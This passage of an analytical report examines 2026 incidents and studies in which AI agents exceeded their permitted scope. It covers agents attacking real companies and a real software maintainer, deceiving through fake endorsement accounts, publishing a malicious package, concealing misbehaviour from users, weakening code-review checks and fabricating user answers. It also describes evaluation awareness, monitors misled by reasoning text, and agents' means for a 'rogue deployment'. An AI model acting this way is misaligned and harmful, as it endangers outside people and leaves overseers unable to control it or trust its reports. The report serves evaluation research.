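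A correction in the middle of an attack is a harder test than a rule at the start, because the agent already has a long record of pursuing its plan. So we can't tell from Anthropic's result how many attacks a rule at the start would have prevented. To find out, an evaluator would need to give two groups of agents the same task and only one group the rule. It would also help to compare a general rule ("stay within the range") with one that names the forbidden act, since agents may interpret the general rule generously.

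### Long runs and other agents

Jha and colleagues found that errors made runs two to three times as long, and that runs with unsafe behaviour were longer than other runs with errors. Long runs give agents more opportunities to misbehave, but misbehaviour may also make runs longer, because an agent that misbehaves early needs extra steps to carry out what it has started.

In a preliminary analysis, a limit on the number of steps would have prevented some unsafe behaviour but made the agents much less useful. GPT-5 behaved unsafely at every level of reasoning effort, and higher levels did not make this less frequent.

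When agents can communicate, they can all use what one of them discovers. Trajectory Labs' agents exchanged information about weaknesses and methods of attack. On a deliberately vulnerable copy of Epoch's site, one agent shared a way past the restrictions, and TecnoAndroid reports that another used it to obtain credentials and complete the task. The second agent might not have succeeded alone. Communication can therefore increase the number of successful attacks even if it doesn't make any agent more willing to attack.

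Contact with other agents might also make an agent more willing to follow a plan, because the plan may look acceptable when hundreds of others are already following it. These effects can't be separated in the Hugging Face incident, because agents that found the message board both gained information and saw that others were using it. An evaluator could separate them by giving some isolated agents the same information without any sign that others were using it.

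### Does the set-up explain everything?

The Associated Press reports that some industry critics attribute many of these events to security lapses by the companies. On that view, the agents did what the testers had made possible, and the remedy is better testing. AISI partly agrees about its own case, saying its design choices enabled the behaviour to some degree.

The test set-up convincingly explains why the attacks reached real people, but only partly explains why the agents attempted them. If the network had been properly isolated, Mythos 5 could not have contacted the maintainer it tried to deceive. But AISI found that some agents went out of scope even when their instructions contained everything they needed to solve the task as intended, so the misconfigured prompts can't be the only cause. Those tasks were still difficult, though, and an agent that fails to find the solution may act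 as though none exists.

Differences between models under the same set-up are stronger evidence that the behaviour depends partly on the model. Mythos 5 and Opus 5.5 had the same temptations and the same missing filters in AISI's 100 scenarios, but only Mythos 5 tried to attack outsiders. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that Anthropic and AISI agree that Mythos 5 was the most aggressive model they tested, but disagree about whether the newer models improved through better training or because they recognised the test. If they recognised it, part of the difference would still depend on the set-up, because a more convincing test might raise the newer models' attack rates.

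When the behaviour needs both a trigger and a susceptible model, we cannot say what percentage of it the set-up produces. Suppose that model A goes out of scope in 60 per cent of impossible tasks and in no solvable ones, while model B never does so. The task appears to cause all of the behaviour if we compare A's two rates, but the model appears to cause all of it if we compare A with B on the impossible tasks. Both comparisons are correct, because either making the tasks solvable or using model B would have prevented the behaviour.

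Anthropic has revised its diagnosis of its own four incidents. According to MINT Research's *Agents and AI Security* (2026), it now identifies one operational security failure and two alignment problems: motivated reasoning, and a willingness to cause harm in pursuit of a narrow task. Google's incidents also happened in tests by Irregular, but its account suggests that its model behaved differently. TechRadar's *Google's Gemini hacked three companies during Irregular AI testing* quotes a Google vice president as saying that the model stopped in all three cases. This claim comes from the developer, and the model had already guessed its way into real systems before it stopped. But an agent that stops does less harm than one that continues under the same faulty conditions.

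The argument also has a moral version, that we shouldn't blame a model for failing a rigged test. The reply is that a trigger in the test doesn't excuse an act the model recognised as out of scope, since an agent given an impossible task can report that it is impossible. The test designers are responsible for the pressure they create and for any missing safeguards, but a developer still has reason to worry about a model that proceeds after recognising that it lacks permission.

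This reply is strong for the Hugging Face agents that wrote down that they were allowed to attack only one server. It is weaker for Trajectory Labs' agents, because stopping would have disobeyed a direct order, although they could have kept searching public pages without impersonating anyone. The obstacle also doesn't explain what agents leave out of their reports. In the experiment by Jha and colleagues, agents didn't tell the user about roughly half of their medium- and high-severity behaviours. Some omissions may be poor summaries, but an agent that finds a file missing doesn't have to conceal how it looked for a replacement.

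Evaluators could measure the contribution of the set-up more directly by comparing a test that includes all seven suspected conditions with seven versions that each leave out one. Detecting a fall in the behaviour from 30 to 10 per cent of runs, with the usual standards of reliability, takes about 62 independent runs for each of the eight versions. The total, roughly 500, is as many as AISI used for a single model. Evaluators would need more runs if the scenarios resembled one another. The design would miss the effect of conditions that can replace one another, such as an order to persist and an impossible task, because removing either would leave the other in place. Evaluators would need to remove such pairs together to see their full effect.

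## Did the model know that it was acting in the real world?

The same break-in can call for quite different changes to a model, depending on whether the agent knew the company it attacked was real. If the agent mistook the company for part of an exercise, better information about the setting would correct the mistake. Such information would do little to stop an agent that recognised the company as real and attacked it anyway, disregarding a limit.

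The cases from 2026 include models that seemed to know they were acting in the real world, models that seemed not to, and some that fit neither description. In Anthropic's misconfigured tests, Mythos 5 mostly described the real internet as a simulation. Opus 4.7 recognised its target as a real company but assumed that the company was part of the exercise. Some of the agents that Trajectory Labs tested recognised a local copy of Epoch AI's website as a copy and went back to the real one, which is hard to explain as confusion.

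### How suspicion of a test can bias the result

Evaluation awareness is a model's recognition, right or wrong, that someone is testing it. A model that suspects people are grading its conduct may behave better than usual. A model that concludes that nothing around it is real may behave worse, because it sees nobody to harm. If a is the share of runs in which the model suspects a test, then:

measured rate = a × rate when it suspects a test + (1 − a) × rate when it does not

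Here are two invented models that each suspect a test in 75 per cent of runs:

| | Misbehaves when it suspects a test | Misbehaves otherwise | Measured rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 2% | 10% | 4% |
| Model B | 20% | 2% | 15.5% |

When Model A takes the setting to be real, it misbehaves five times as often as Model B, but it looks almost four times better in the test.

Anthropic found a pattern similar to Model B's in a simulated capture-the-flag exercise whose only solution lay outside the permitted scope. Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action, such as deceiving a person or planting a malicious file, in 82 per cent of 150 runs. Opus 5 did so in 31 per cent and Mythos 5.1 in 33 per cent. In all of these runs, the model's reasoning treated either the setting or the people in it as fake.

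The models were right about that, and a more convincing test might have produced lower rates. But the claim that nothing is real might also be an excuse for what a model is about to do, in which case a more convincing test would change little.

Evaluation awareness is hard to measure in security tests. *Value Leakage* (2026) gives a model judge a scale from 1 to 7, on which 5 means the model clearly recognises a test and 7 means that this recognition dominates its reasoning and shapes its behaviour. The judge counts remarks about a sandbox or a simulated environment as signs of awareness. But the instructions for a capture-the-flag exercise often describe a simulation, so an agent could score highly just for repeating what the testers told it. A single scale also can't distinguish Model A from Model B.

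If a model mentions tests very often, an evaluator may discard the result. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) cites an outside evaluator that declined to assess a leading model's alignment for this reason.

### What the testers and their critics concluded

In August, AISI called its evidence on what the agents believed "a mixed picture". Its October findings were less favourable to Mythos 5. Kumari reports in *Anthropic's Mythos 5 ignored risks, targeted real GitHub project in test* that the model kept attacking after repeatedly receiving information that its targets were real people unrelated to the test. When AISI asked whether continuing would cause harm, the model often acknowledged that it would.

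In July, Anthropic explained the incidents as an honest mistake about the setting. Its September report, *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), instead attributed them to biased reasoning and recklessness. The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models* nevertheless summarised the new assessment in terms much closer to the July explanation, saying that the environment had accidentally lied to the model "and the model believed it".

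Some outside experts think the instructions explain most of the behaviour. "You ask an AI system to hack, and it hacks," Melanie Mitchell of the Santa Fe Institute said in Scientific American's *AI agents went rogue again*. She thinks that talk of models "going rogue" obscures the human decisions that made the incidents possible. Willison was not surprised that agents with open internet access and no cyber classifiers attacked real targets.

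Marius Hobbhahn, head of Apollo Research, stresses that agents from several developers took routes nobody had authorised, even though the developers have strong financial reasons to prevent this.

These readings lead to different predictions about what an agent will do when clearly told that a target is off limits. An agent that is only following an instruction to hack should stop, but a reckless one may continue.

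### Reading the written reasoning

Anthropic compared what Mythos 5 wrote during the incident with how the same model judged the evidence out of context. Anthropic showed each reply from the agent's tools to a separate copy of Mythos 5 and asked whether it came from a real or a simulated system. The copies attributed 79 per cent of the replies to real systems. During the incident, the agent clearly labelled evidence as real only three times, after about 1 per cent of its actions. Its reasoning treated the evidence as simulated in 72 per cent of cases and ignored the question in the rest.

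This comparison may overstate the agent's bias. Unlike the agent, the copies had to answer a direct question. The agent had also been told in its instructions that it had no internet access, and a good exercise should look real in isolation.

A simple calculation shows how much weight those instructions deserve. Suppose that an agent initially gives a 1 per cent chance that its connection is real, and that each realistic reply is three times as likely on the real internet as in a simulation. After five independent replies, the odds are:

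(1 ÷ 99) × 3⁵ ≈ 2.5 to 1, or about 71 per cent in favour of a real connection

Even a strong initial belief should therefore give way fairly quickly. Real pieces of evidence are less independent than this, because a simulation that can fake one website convincingly can probably fake others. This makes Mythos 5's initial conclusion more defensible than it appears from the gap between 79 and 1 per cent. But the agent continued for more than 1,800 actions without systematically testing that conclusion. It had also written early on that publishing its package on the real internet would be "NOT okay".

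Anthropic's internal research model did run such tests, but it still leaned towards believing it was in a simulation. It labelled 31 per cent of the evidence as real during its main deliberation, while a separate copy labelled 66 per cent of the same evidence as real.

Training may have encouraged the model to assume that it was in a simulation. Many of Anthropic's training environments are simulations, so a model that is unsure will usually be right to guess that it is in one. That would explain why the model mistook a real setting for a simulated one, but not why it assumed that aggressive actions are acceptable whenever a setting might be simulated.

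Models also leave things out of their written reasoning. In AISI's tests of cheating, they often did not mention the cheating. The reasoning they do write can mislead a judge. One of Anthropic's monitors flagged about 1 per cent of Mythos 5's actions when given the reasoning, but about 50 per cent when given only the instructions, actions and tool outputs.

### Asking the model

Researchers can also stop a transcript at a chosen point, insert a question and record the model's answer. Anthropic asked Mythos 5 at many points whether its actions might affect real systems. The share of answers that acknowledged this possibility peaked at about 88 per cent shortly after the agent committed to publishing the malicious package. It fell to about 15 per cent within roughly 180 further actions and was near zero when the agent published the package.

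Anthropic takes the early peak as a sign that the model knowingly did something that might cause harm. The later fall is harder to interpret, because by then each new answer drew on a long record of the agent's own remarks about a simulation.

The answers also depended on the supposed reader. Mythos 5 acknowledged possible harm in 13 per cent of answers when asked an ordinary question and in 27 per cent when Anthropic described the answer as a private note. At least some of the answers therefore reflect something other than the evidence about the setting.

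Opus 4.7 changed its answers even more. When asked whether it had permission to access the real company's system, it answered yes in 75 per cent of cases. Anthropic then asked who had given that permission and whether it covered a real company's production system, and the model admitted every time that it had no permission. The follow-up question strongly hinted at the right answer, so these admissions may show only that the model could work it out when prompted, not that it had known all along.

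### Changing the evidence in front of the model

Researchers can use replays to test what an agent's behaviour depends on without relying on the agent's own explanation. They edit a transcript, let the model continue from that point many times, and count how often it still attacks.

Anthropic replayed the moment when Opus 4.7 found the real company's site:

| What the researchers added | Any action against the real site | Altering data, scanning or trying to bypass a login |
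|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 69% | 21% |
| A record showing that the business was years old | 67% | 17% |
| A notice that access was not permitted | 23% | 2% |
| A note from the operator prohibiting access | 0% | 0% |

Opus 4.7 already described the company as real, so evidence that it was real made almost no difference, but evidence about permission made a large difference. This fits Mitchell's explanation well, because the agent attacked what it took to be an assigned target and stopped when the operator ruled that target out. The agent was still careless, since it raised the question of permission in its reasoning in only 1.5 per cent of replays.

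Mythos 5 responded differently. When Anthropic added hints that the internet was real just before the agent committed to its plan, the share of replays in which it wrote that the target might be real rose from about 11 to 88 per cent, but the share in which it went ahead stayed at about 45 per cent. Only an unambiguous statement that the host was on the public internet stopped it from publishing the package by the original route, and in 22 per cent of the replays with that statement, it looked for a simulated way to publish it.

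An agent could write that its environment "might be real", still think a simulation more likely, and continue without contradicting itself. It would nevertheless be taking a serious risk with other people's systems, so recklessness describes its behaviour better than certain knowledge does.

Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) examines the runs in which Mythos 5 acted against real people and organisations during AISI's July test. According to Infobae's *Un modelo de Anthropic siguió un ciberataque contra una persona real* (2026), Mythos 5 started the attack on the software project in 83 per cent of replays. When Anthropic edited the model's notes beforehand to warn that its actions could hurt real people, the share fell to 13 per cent. Once the attack was under way, the model stopped on its own in 2 per cent of replays, and in only 5 per cent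 when it had explicit evidence that it was dealing with real developers.

Anthropic calls this resistance "momentum". An experiment on the earlier package incident supports the idea. A reminder to stay within scope stopped Mythos 5 in 90 per cent of replays when it was the last thing the model read, but in only 40 per cent when the model had taken three more turns after reading it. Simple instruction-following doesn't explain why an agent would disregard a valid instruction after only three turns.

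Hundreds of replays of one transcript still cover only one situation, and misbehaviour already in the transcript can carry over into them. Evidence added to a replay can also be unconvincing. If researchers tell the model that it is dealing with real people, the statement is presumably false, and a model that detects this has a reason to ignore it.

### Looking inside the model

A model's activations are the numbers it computes while processing text, and they may contain information missing from its written reasoning. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* trained a linear probe, a simple classifier that takes activations as input, to separate test prompts from prompts in ordinary use. The probe scored above 0.7 at the best layer in each of six models. A score of 0.5 is chance, and 0.7 means the probe rates a random test prompt as more test-like than a random ordinary one 70 per cent of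 the time.

The activations therefore differ, but the models may not use the difference. Test prompts may also have a distinctive format or subject, and a probe could be detecting that instead of awareness.

Anthropic used a tool that translates a model's activations into short explanations in English. Mythos 5 explicitly described its surroundings as simulated when taking 234 of its actions. For 44 of these (19 per cent), the tool's explanation indicated that the surroundings were real, which could be a sign of hidden doubt. But the tool can produce false explanations, and interpreting the 19 per cent would require knowing how often it gives the same reading when an agent really is in a simulation. Anthropic regards these results as only weakly suggestive.

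To find out whether such a state influences behaviour, researchers have to alter it. They can estimate the direction in the activations that separates test prompts from ordinary ones, subtract it while the model works, and check whether misbehaviour becomes more common. They also need to subtract a random direction of the same size, because any change to the activations might affect behaviour. Anthropic read the internal states of Mythos 5 but did not alter them, so its results can't show that a hidden recognition that it was on the real internet affected the attack.

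### The comparison with ape language research

A broader objection is that researchers attribute beliefs and motives to AI models too readily. *Lessons from a Chimp* (Summerfield, Luettgau and colleagues, 2025) compares research on AI scheming with attempts in the 1960s and 1970s to teach apes language. All twelve authors were at AISI, which reported the Mythos 5 attack a year later.

The ape researchers collected impressive anecdotes, such as the chimpanzee Washoe signing "water bird" on seeing a swan. The psychologist Herb Terrace then recorded every exchange between his own chimpanzee, Nim, and its trainers, and found that the trainers had been unconsciously prompting the signs. Summerfield and colleagues see similar faults in studies of scheming:

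- **Anecdotes.** A well-known story has GPT-4 hiring a worker online and lying to him about being blind. Accounts often omit that a researcher had suggested the website and did the browsing.
- **Missing controls.** Many studies report that a model sometimes falls short of perfect behaviour, without showing how often ordinary errors would produce the same result.
- **Weak theory.** A model that wavers between finishing a task and obeying an order to shut down looks sinister. It might waver in the same way between two conflicting instructions about which dessert to recommend.
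- **Mental vocabulary.** Words such as "pretend" and "willing" imply beliefs and intentions that the experiments have not established.

The authors do not claim that scheming is impossible, and they respond to several likely objections. One is that anecdotes are enough when the worst case matters. They accept that anecdotes can draw attention to a risk, but compare a single case to a tennis player wrongly calling a ball out. Only repeated wrong calls would show whether the player cheats or made a mistake.

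Another reply is that the danger justifies accepting weaker evidence. They answer that a claim's importance should not change how likely we think it is. That seems right, though a developer can reasonably take precautions against something that is only 10 per cent likely. They concede that the comparison with apes fails in one respect, because AI models are improving quickly and careful controls take time.

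The incidents of 2026 partly answer Summerfield and colleagues' objection to elaborate fictional scenarios that invite unethical behaviour. Nobody wrote AISI's July test to invite deception, and the maintainer was a real person. Hobbhahn, a co-author of three of the papers that Summerfield and colleagues criticise, can also point to similar behaviour in models from several developers.

But the warning about anecdotes still applies, as Anthropic's research model shows. In July, Anthropic contrasted this model, which had stopped after recognising a real company, with two older models that had not. It cautiously suggested that more advanced models might respond better. When Anthropic later replayed that moment, the research model stopped within ten actions only 5.5 per cent of the time.

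The main reports of 2026 meet the objection to different degrees:

| Report | Evidence beyond anecdotes | Control conditions | Claims about beliefs or motives |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, July | Few cases from a large search | None | Strong, and partly withdrawn later |
| AISI, August | Affected runs and total runs | None | Left open |
| Wijk and colleagues | About 1,300 transcripts | None, as the main model was no longer available | Motives assigned by a judge, with little checking |
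| Jha and colleagues | Thousands of runs | Runs without errors | Few, since they mostly count actions |
| Anthropic, September | Many replays of a few transcripts | Real, fake and neutral edits | Detailed, with stated doubts |

Jha and colleagues answer the objection best on the question of what triggers misbehaviour, but they did not study whether agents knew that they were acting in the real world. Anthropic's September assessment is the strongest of these reports on that question. It also shows that a neutral edit is useful for comparison, because part of any effect may come from interrupting the model's reasoning. When a neutral sentence was inserted into the research model's reasoning, the model stopped in 14 per cent of replays, up from 5.5 per cent. With a sentence stating that the target was real, it stopped in 100 per cent, which an interruption can't explain.

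The assessment is still limited because Anthropic was studying its own models, relied mostly on other models to grade the results, and could not check every grade. It trusts comparisons between conditions more than any single percentage, which is sensible because grading errors should affect both conditions about equally. Its researchers also sometimes disagreed about what it means for a model to hold a belief.

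In AISI's July case, it is easier to establish that the agent deceived someone than that it knew it was acting in the real world. Summerfield and colleagues call an agent deceptive only if it gives false information while keeping an accurate account of the facts. Mythos 5 met that standard when it used a second account to vouch for its code. According to a summary of its reasoning that Willison reproduces, the agent planned to make the endorsement look independent, so it had an accurate account of where the endorsement came from. It may still have thought that the person it was deceiving was simulated.

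## What do test results say about ordinary use?

A misbehaviour rate measured in a test needs adjusting before it can be used to estimate the rate in ordinary use, because tests contain far more of the conditions that provoke misbehaviour. An agent that goes out of scope in a third of AISI's scenarios may do so very rarely in an office, where most tasks have a permitted solution. But companies and their customers run agents far more often than evaluators do, so even a very low rate can produce many incidents.

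### Adjusting for how often each condition occurs

If an evaluator knows how often the behaviour occurs under each condition, the rate in use is a weighted average:

rate in use = sum over all conditions of (rate under the condition × share of use in which the condition occurs)

In an invented example, a model goes out of scope in 20 per cent of runs under provoking conditions, such as an impossible task, and in 0.1 per cent of other runs. If 35 per cent of the runs in a test are provoking, the test shows:

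0.35 × 20% + 0.65 × 0.1% ≈ 7.1%

If only one run in a thousand is provoking in ordinary use, the rate there is:

0.001 × 20% + 0.999 × 0.1% ≈ 0.12%

The test rate is about 60 times the rate in ordinary use, which is 0.12 per cent. If people run the model a million times a day, that is still 1,200 cases a day.

About 1,000 of those 1,200 cases come from runs without provocation, and the test provides little information about such runs. A test of 500 runs would include 325 of them, most likely with no cases. The true rate in such runs could then be anything from zero to 0.9 per cent. Even if the evaluator knew the 20 per cent figure exactly, the forecast for a million runs would range from 200 to about 9,400 cases. Adding more provoking runs to the test would not narrow that range.

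The forecast also depends on how common provoking conditions are in use:

| Provoking share of use | Rate in use | Cases per million runs |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0.12% | 1,200 |
| 1% | 0.30% | 3,000 |
| 10% | 2.1% | 21,000 |

The last row may be realistic when the provocation is mild. Missing files and refused permissions are routine in office work, and they were enough to trigger unsafe behaviour in the experiment by Jha and colleagues.

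The formula assumes that a model behaves the same way under a given condition in a test and in use. That assumption is wrong if the model changes its behaviour when it suspects it is being tested. The formula also needs a separate rate for every combination of conditions that affect one another. Seven conditions that are each present or absent give 128 combinations, far more than any of the 2026 tests covered.

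### What real coding sessions contain

Researchers can avoid these assumptions by studying real use. Transluce did so in *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild*, which covers 8,600 sessions in which agents wrote software. Some sessions came from Transluce's staff and the rest from SWE-chat, a public collection of sessions from developers who opted in.

The researchers looked for monitor evasion and overselling. Monitor evasion means weakening a check on the agent's own work without the user's permission. It is the closest equivalent in ordinary coding to tampering with a scorer. Overselling means giving the user a false impression of how complete or well tested the work is. The researchers counted a case as severe if the misconduct was flagrant or had serious consequences, such as unreviewed code reaching a live product. Severe monitor evasion occurred in 1.9 per cent of SWE-chat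 sessions and severe overselling in 1.8 per cent.

In one session, an agent removed the requirement for a human reviewer, merged its own changes and then restored the requirement. In another, the tool for asking the user questions was broken and returned only empty replies. The agent made up the user's answers and recorded them as decisions for other agents to follow.

The researchers used Claude Opus 5 to judge the sessions, then GPT-5.6 Sol to argue against every case that Opus had marked as severe. They also read samples of the results and revised the rules several times. These checks mainly targeted false alarms. The researchers found it much harder to catch an agent that misled the user by leaving something out, so the true rates may be higher.

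Almost half of the severe cases of monitor evasion came from a single developer, possibly because their instructions contained detailed rules about review. Without those cases, the rate would be about 1 per cent. On the other hand, many sessions involved no review or monitoring, so the agent had nothing to evade. If half of the sessions had a check, the rate among those would be 3.8 per cent.

A larger study, *How Coding Agents Fail Their Users* (Tang, Chen and colleagues, 2026), examined 20,574 sessions from 1,639 software projects. It counted an episode only if the developer visibly objected to what the agent had done. GPT-5.4 first identified 29,896 candidate episodes, and a second pass rejected almost half of them because the conversation did not support them. Two experts checked 200 of the remaining 16,118 and judged 93 per cent to be genuine.

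The agent broke an explicit instruction in 38 per cent of the episodes, or about 30 such episodes per 100 sessions. Many of these were trivial, such as asking for confirmation after the developer had told the agent not to. In about 10 per cent of episodes, the agent went beyond the task on its own initiative. The judge classed 90.5 per cent of episodes as requiring extra effort and reducing trust rather than causing irreversible damage, but its severity ratings matched the experts' only 64 per cent of the time.

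The overall rate of episodes fell over the period, while broken instructions and false reports made up a growing share of them. Because the overall rate fell, this doesn't necessarily mean that either became more common.

Tang and colleagues relied on developers' objections, so they could not see cases where a developer silently deleted bad code or believed an agent's false report. Their method is therefore good at finding annoying behaviour but tends to miss successful deception. Transluce's judge could find deception that the user had missed, if the transcript contained evidence of it.

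The two studies are not independent, because Tang and colleagues also took 5,785 of their sessions from SWE-chat. Claude models produced about 95 per cent of the labelled responses in that collection, so it provides little evidence about other developers' models. Neither study was designed to measure attacks on outside organisations.

### What OpenAI measured in its own traffic

A developer can search far more conversations than outsiders can. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues at OpenAI (2026) analysed about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations from August 2025 to March 2026. They used models to count instances of 20 kinds of misbehaviour, including disallowed content and deceiving the user about tools.

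In "calculator hacking", a model uses its web browser to do arithmetic but behaves as if it had run a search. GPT-5.4 did this in 35.2 of every 100,000 replies.

That rate is much lower than the rates from agent tests, but it is measured per reply. If each of an agent's 200 steps independently carried the same risk, the behaviour would occur in about 6.8 per cent of runs. Rates per reply, per session and per run can't be compared without a conversion like this, though real steps are unlikely to be independent.

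The conversations came only from users who let OpenAI use their data to improve its models. The researchers left out ChatGPT Enterprise, temporary chats and conversations with attachments. They also left out Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, and the interface that other companies use to build products on its models. Those two are where an agent is most likely to have the tools and permissions to attack something. For a separate experiment, the researchers used about 120,000 Codex sessions from OpenAI's own employees.

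Each of these samples leaves out a different part of real use:

| Study | Whose sessions | What it is likely to miss |
|---|---|---|
| Transluce | Developers who opted in, and Transluce's staff | Misleading omissions; private commercial projects |
| Tang and colleagues | Developers who opted in or left their logs in public projects | Anything the developer did not object to |
| Williams and colleagues, ChatGPT | Users who allowed OpenAI to use their data | Business customers and most work by agents |
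| Williams and colleagues, Codex | OpenAI's employees | Use outside OpenAI; sessions for which it lacked the full code |

People who share their sessions may also differ from those who don't. A bank's programmers, for example, are unlikely to publish theirs, and their agents may work under stricter controls but also encounter more valuable targets.

### Replaying real tasks with a new model

Developers cannot study ordinary use of a model before they release it. To forecast how often a new model would misbehave, Williams and colleagues took real conversations with an older model, cut each one off after a user message, and had the new model write the next reply. They used the rate of misbehaviour in these replies as their forecast. After the release, they counted misbehaviour in real traffic in the same way.

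The conditions then occur about as often as they do in use, so the results don't need to be reweighted. The method assumes that people will ask the new model for much the same things as the old one, and that the replay reproduces the real product's tools and settings.

The forecasts were good at predicting large changes. When the rate of a behaviour changed by at least half, they got the direction right 84 per cent of the time. OpenAI's usual tests, which consist of prompts that had caused trouble before, covered 13 of these cases. The forecasts got the direction right in 12 of them, and the usual tests in seven.

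The forecasts were less accurate as estimates of exact rates. For GPT-5.4, assuming that nothing would change from the previous model worked about as well overall. The worst forecast was for calculator hacking, at 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies, while the actual rate was about 21 times as high, at 35.2. The main cause was that the replay did not match the real product closely enough. The researchers estimate that with a perfect match, the largest error would have been a factor of about 2.5.

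The researchers fixed the GPT-5.4 forecasts before looking at the real results, which makes the comparison more convincing. However, the forecasts included a change to the method made after the model's release.

Replays also look much less like tests than conventional tests do. The researchers showed complete transcripts to separate copies of GPT-5.2 and asked whether each was a test. The copies classified 5.4 per cent of real conversations as tests, compared with 5.1 per cent of replays and at least 98.9 per cent of transcripts from each conventional test. Because the copies were asked directly, these figures don't show whether a model recognises a test unprompted while working. But the similarity between replays and real conversations removes one of the main reasons to expect different behaviour in use.

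Agents are harder to replay because their next step depends on files, websites and other systems that may have changed. Letting an unreleased model act on live systems could cause the harm the test is meant to predict. In the Codex experiment, another model simulated the tools' replies using the original session, a copy of the code from that time, examples of earlier replies and read-only access to network services.

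A judge asked to pick the real continuation from a pair chose the simulated one 49.5 per cent of the time, close to the 50 per cent expected from guessing. When the simulation ran without the extra help, the judge chose it only 11.6 per cent of the time. The researchers had tuned the simulation against this judge, so another judge might spot differences that it missed. Replaying GPT-5.4's sessions with GPT-5.4 itself also produced misbehaviour at rates similar to the real ones. This is encouraging, but it is an easier test than forecasting a new model's behaviour.

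Outsiders can use the same method with public conversations. The OpenAI researchers tried it with WildChat, a collection of conversations from 2023 and 2024 that users had agreed to make public. The average error was a factor of 2.4, compared with 1.75 for recent private data. That is accurate enough to tell a common problem from a rare one, but the researchers tested it only on chat, not on agents.

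### Predicting behaviour too rare to appear in a test

A failure that occurs once in ten million conversations has only about a 10 per cent chance of appearing in a million replays. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, try to predict such failures from the near misses in a much smaller sample.

Models choose their words partly at random, so a request that gets a safe answer today may get a harmful one on another attempt. The researchers estimate the probability of the behaviour for each request, which they call its elicitation probability. In a larger sample, the riskiest request will usually be riskier than any in the small one. The method predicts how much riskier by giving each request a score:

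score = −log(−log p)

Here p is the elicitation probability. For many kinds of data, statistical theory predicts that the highest scores rise linearly with the logarithm of the number of requests. The researchers fit a line to the ten highest scores and extend it.

Suppose that the riskiest 1 in 100 requests have an elicitation probability of at least 0.01 per cent, and the riskiest 1 in 1,000 at least 0.1 per cent. Extending the line gives:

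| Riskiest share of requests | Elicitation probability of at least | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 0.01% | Measured |
| 1 in 1,000 | 0.1% | Measured |
| 1 in 10,000 | 0.6% | Forecast |
| 1 in 100,000 | 2.1% | Forecast |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 5.4% | Forecast |

A developer that tested only 1,000 requests, once each, would probably have seen nothing wrong. With the forecast, it learns that a few requests in a million may each produce the behaviour about one in every 20 times they are sent.

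Jones and colleagues tested the method on Claude models from 2024, mainly with requests for instructions to make dangerous substances. When they used 900 requests to predict how risky the riskiest of 90,000 would be, the forecast was within a factor of ten of the actual value 86 per cent of the time, compared with 72 per cent across all sample sizes. The method underestimated the risk in 34 per cent of cases, while a simpler statistical method did so in 72 per cent.

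The researchers also tested the forecasting method on multiple-choice questions about seeking power, avoiding shutdown and moving the model's own data elsewhere, varying the model's standing instructions. For questions where no instructions in the small sample had made the model favour the bad answer, the forecast of that answer's highest probability was off by 14 percentage points on average. Answering multiple-choice questions is also very different from breaking into a server.

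A tenfold error is tolerable when deciding whether a risk needs attention, but not when ranking two models whose rates differ threefold.

The method assumes that the small sample comes from the same mix of requests as later use. In the earlier example, where one run in a thousand is provoking, a sample of 500 ordinary runs would contain no provoking run about 60 per cent of the time. The line would then be based only on runs without provocation, and extending it could badly underestimate the risk.

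Cost is the other obstacle for agents. For much of their work, the researchers could calculate the probability of a particular sentence directly, but an agent can misbehave in many ways over hundreds of steps. Estimating its elicitation probabilities would mean repeating each task many times. A typical successful run of GPT-6.2 Astra on AISI's hardest range cost $168. At that price, running each of 1,000 tasks a hundred times would cost nearly $17 million. Shorter tasks would be much cheaper, and an evaluator could stop repeating any task that looks safe.

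### Do tests without filters resemble real use?

AISI ran its July test with open internet access and some safety filters off, so ITWeb's *AI risk moves from what agents can see* says "this is not what a production deployment looks like". A released model comes with its filters and usual refusals, and its buyers will seldom give it a hacking exercise that can't be solved. On this view, the published attack rates are weak evidence of how products behave.

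The argument is right about the rates, but released products may still show the behaviour. ITWeb describes a software developer in Melbourne who asked his personal agent whether it could move him up the waiting list for a gym class. The agent cancelled the booking of the person at the top of the list, which the booking software should not have allowed, and could not undo the cancellation. A filter for hacking requests would probably not have blocked the developer's message. Neither this anecdote nor the incidents that users post online can establish a rate, but the severe cases in Transluce's sessions also came from agents doing ordinary work.

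*The Tireless Threat* (2026), a newsletter article, reports that some OpenAI agents tried to extract data from the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare and a digital library at the University of New Mexico while doing research tasks rather than hacking exercises. The article does not report that these tasks took place in a released product, so the incidents are evidence that the behaviour extends beyond hacking tests, but weaker evidence that customers will encounter it.

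The opposing view is that these tests most closely resemble how agents are used inside the AI companies. *Frontier AI models are already misbehaving* reports that agents there work autonomously, with broad permissions, on the research and infrastructure for the next generation of models, and that they could exploit weaknesses in the monitoring. METR concluded that in February and March 2026 these agents plausibly had the means, motive and opportunity to start a small "rogue deployment", a group of agents running without human knowledge or permission. METR did not think the agents could make such a deployment highly robust against attempts to stop it.

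This supports the claim about permissions better than the claim about filters, because the monitoring exists even though it has weaknesses. Internal agents also spend much of their time on research and engineering. But in METR's earlier tests, models gamed the scoring far more often on research engineering tasks than on its general collection of tasks, so research engineering may provoke misbehaviour too. The model behind most of the Hugging Face attack was an internal research model, so the incident is direct evidence about the kind of system that only a developer's staff use.

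Tests run without filters are a much better guide to a developer's internal use of its models than to its products. Even for internal use, the test rates need reweighting, because most internal tasks presumably have a legitimate solution.

Customers fall in between, since they can keep the filters on and still give an agent wide permissions. Help Net Security's *AI agents inherit employee access, and nobody’s watching how they use it* (2026) reports figures that the security company Nudge Security gathered from its own customers. The median organisation with at least one agent had seven. The agents often used the login credentials of the employee who created them, so an agent built by a sales manager could reach whatever the manager could.

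A test that resembled ordinary use would keep the product's filters on, give the agent an employee's access and set it office tasks, some of which fail for everyday reasons. Checking the result against real use would still be difficult, because the actions of an agent working under an employee's login are recorded in the company's logs as the employee's.
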